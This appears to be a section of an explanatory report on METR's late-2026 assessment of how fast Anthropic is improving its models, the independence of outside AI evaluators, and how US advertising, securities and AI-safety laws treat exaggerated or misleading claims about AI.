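In November METR published two more documents, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR thought progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses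 of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets that threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

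*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

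If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the true figure has a nearly even chance of being above two. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which might reduce that chance to a third. Few readers would infer a one-in-three chance from "not yet". METR could catch this only because it had read both versions. It has also prompted changes before. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

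Readers can't check METR's work in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the acceleration. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, especially if rapid progress is dangerous, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could also give it. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that the cuts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue. He supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

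Even a figure that survives checking can easily mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains how this could be true even if the company improves its models only twice as fast. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires finding better methods two to three times as fast. That takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' output, so that output would have to rise four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

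METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An evangelist who told an audience that AI made Anthropic's researchers 12 times faster would still be quoting a real result, but many listeners would conclude that the models were improving at that speed. Journalists can also drop the qualifications from a careful estimate. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, omitting the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

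### Who pays the evaluators?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Critics worry more about METR's social ties and Anthropic's power over it than about money. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

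Gyges wrote in September, before METR's autumn reviews. Those reviews count against the charge that METR is too friendly to criticise, since a captured evaluator would probably not have called Anthropic's report inadequate or drawn attention to the gap between its public and private wording. They don't resolve the point about power, because Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

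Anthropic changed its terms for evaluators in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

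Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. One of the evaluators it named is Accenture, a consulting firm that agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help clients adopt it. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in its clients continuing to trust Claude.

Outside auditors should soon become more common. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with the American government. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

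The auditors will therefore start work before those standards are due. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed public rules, but an AI auditor hired in December may have little to check the company's conduct against except the company's own policies. It isn't clear how much the auditors will be able to publish. A promise to hire an auditor is worth more if the contract lets the auditor publish criticism and stops the company from dismissing an auditor who does.

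### When is exaggeration illegal?

American law mostly tolerates vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that Papa John's could keep using the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." because the slogan by itself was too vague to prove or disprove. A vendor can likewise say that its AI "will transform your customer service". If it says that the AI answers 98 per cent of refund e-mails correctly, a court can check that figure against the AI's actual answers.

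This rule makes sense for pizza advertising, but it rewards vague claims about AI. A speaker who gives an audience a grand impression of AI without numbers runs less legal risk than one who slightly inflates a success rate, even if the grand impression misleads people more.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires companies to have evidence for factual claims before they advertise them. An untested claim can therefore be illegal even if it turns out to be true. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which said its software could detect AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy. According to the FTC, its accuracy on general text was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

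The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, who may lose money on false claims about AI without ever using the product. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Presto Automation said that its drive-through ordering system for restaurants removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders, but it didn't fine the company. In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that the app's AI completed purchases by itself. They alleged that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases and that the rate of automation was effectively zero.

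Regulators can demand internal documents, which analysts cannot do. Fees on share trades and merger filings cover much of their cost, so they don't need to win vendors as clients. But these cases involve small companies and facts that were simple to establish once investigated. Such false or unsupported claims, which lawyers call AI washing, are easiest to prove when there is hardly any AI behind them. None of the cases required a regulator to decide whether a leading model "reasons" or will soon do a lawyer's job.

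In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI. Its complaint was about what users might do with the tool, rather than false claims about what AI can do, so the cancellation doesn't mean the FTC has stopped pursuing such claims.

The best-known ruling on a large company came from the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog. Apple had advertised Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone 16, as "available now", although several of the features weren't ready when the phone went on sale in September 2024. In April 2025 the division recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would comply. The division can't fine companies, and the phone had already been on sale for seven months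 when it ruled. It also only had to determine whether the features were available, which is much easier than determining how often they work.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A catastrophe is roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

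A company could break SB 53 by hiding a danger, or by exaggerating or inventing one to make its model sound powerful. This makes the law one of the few checks on the kind of fear-based marketing that Sam Altman accused Anthropic of, though a prosecutor would have to show more than a mistaken forecast. The law does not cover claims about ordinary reliability.

Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September, takes in that much in roughly eight minutes, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine. The rule would also be hard to apply to the wording that METR criticised, because that wording concerned the speed of research, which affects catastrophic risk only indirectly, and METR agreed that the risk itself was low.

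In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged in an early complaint under SB 53 that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. A company that writes its own rules can leave them ambiguous enough to allow this kind of reply. An outside auditor might help by asking what the rules mean before the company releases the model.

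New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the safety documents it required. That was narrower than California's rule, because it covered only those documents and required proof that the developer knew the statement was false or misleading. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Her office said the attorney general could sue large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

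### One company, several documents

Companies describe the same product differently depending on who will read the description and who could sue over it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that answers from the model's slower "thinking" mode were about 80 per cent less likely to contain a factual error than those of its earlier model o3. The comparison used typical ChatGPT questions, with web search switched on. OpenAI also published a system card, a technical and safety report, which gives the underlying rates. GPT-5 made a major factual error in 4.8 per cent of its answers, and o3 in 22 per cent. On a set of hard factual questions without web search, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time.

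OpenAI's launch claim was accurate, and the drop from 22 to 4.8 per cent is a large improvement. Still, a buyer can't tell from "80 per cent less likely" whether to check the answers, but can from the 40 per cent figure, at least for a tool that can't search the web. The two documents came out on the same day, so they differ mostly because they were written for different readers.

Fear of lawsuits can make a company more cautious without making it more informative. In its annual report to the SEC, filed about a week before GPT-5 came out, Microsoft warned shareholders that AI methods may be flawed and that AI systems may produce harmful output. It then built GPT-5 into Copilot on the day of the model's release. The warning protects Microsoft from shareholders who later complain that they weren't told about the risk. But it applies equally to every AI product, so a shop owner couldn't use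 it to judge how well Copilot would handle refund e-mails.

In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a filing called an S-1. If an S-1 contains a materially false statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The protection that American law gives to companies' forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares. A chief executive on stage can be vague about the company's own acceleration at little risk, but the people who write the S-1 have to decide which claims about it the company can defend.

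In August Anthropic said the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of two. Mowshowitz reports that its system cards that autumn gave figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its reviews on 5 November, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and that it wasn't relying on what it had observed from current models.

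The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could admit to crossing it without admitting that its August wording had been wrong. Fear of liability may explain the change, but so may METR's criticism five days earlier, or newer models that Anthropic hadn't yet announced. The admission was also less damaging than it might seem, because investors may pay more for Anthropic's shares if AI is speeding up its research, even though safety researchers read the same news as a warning.
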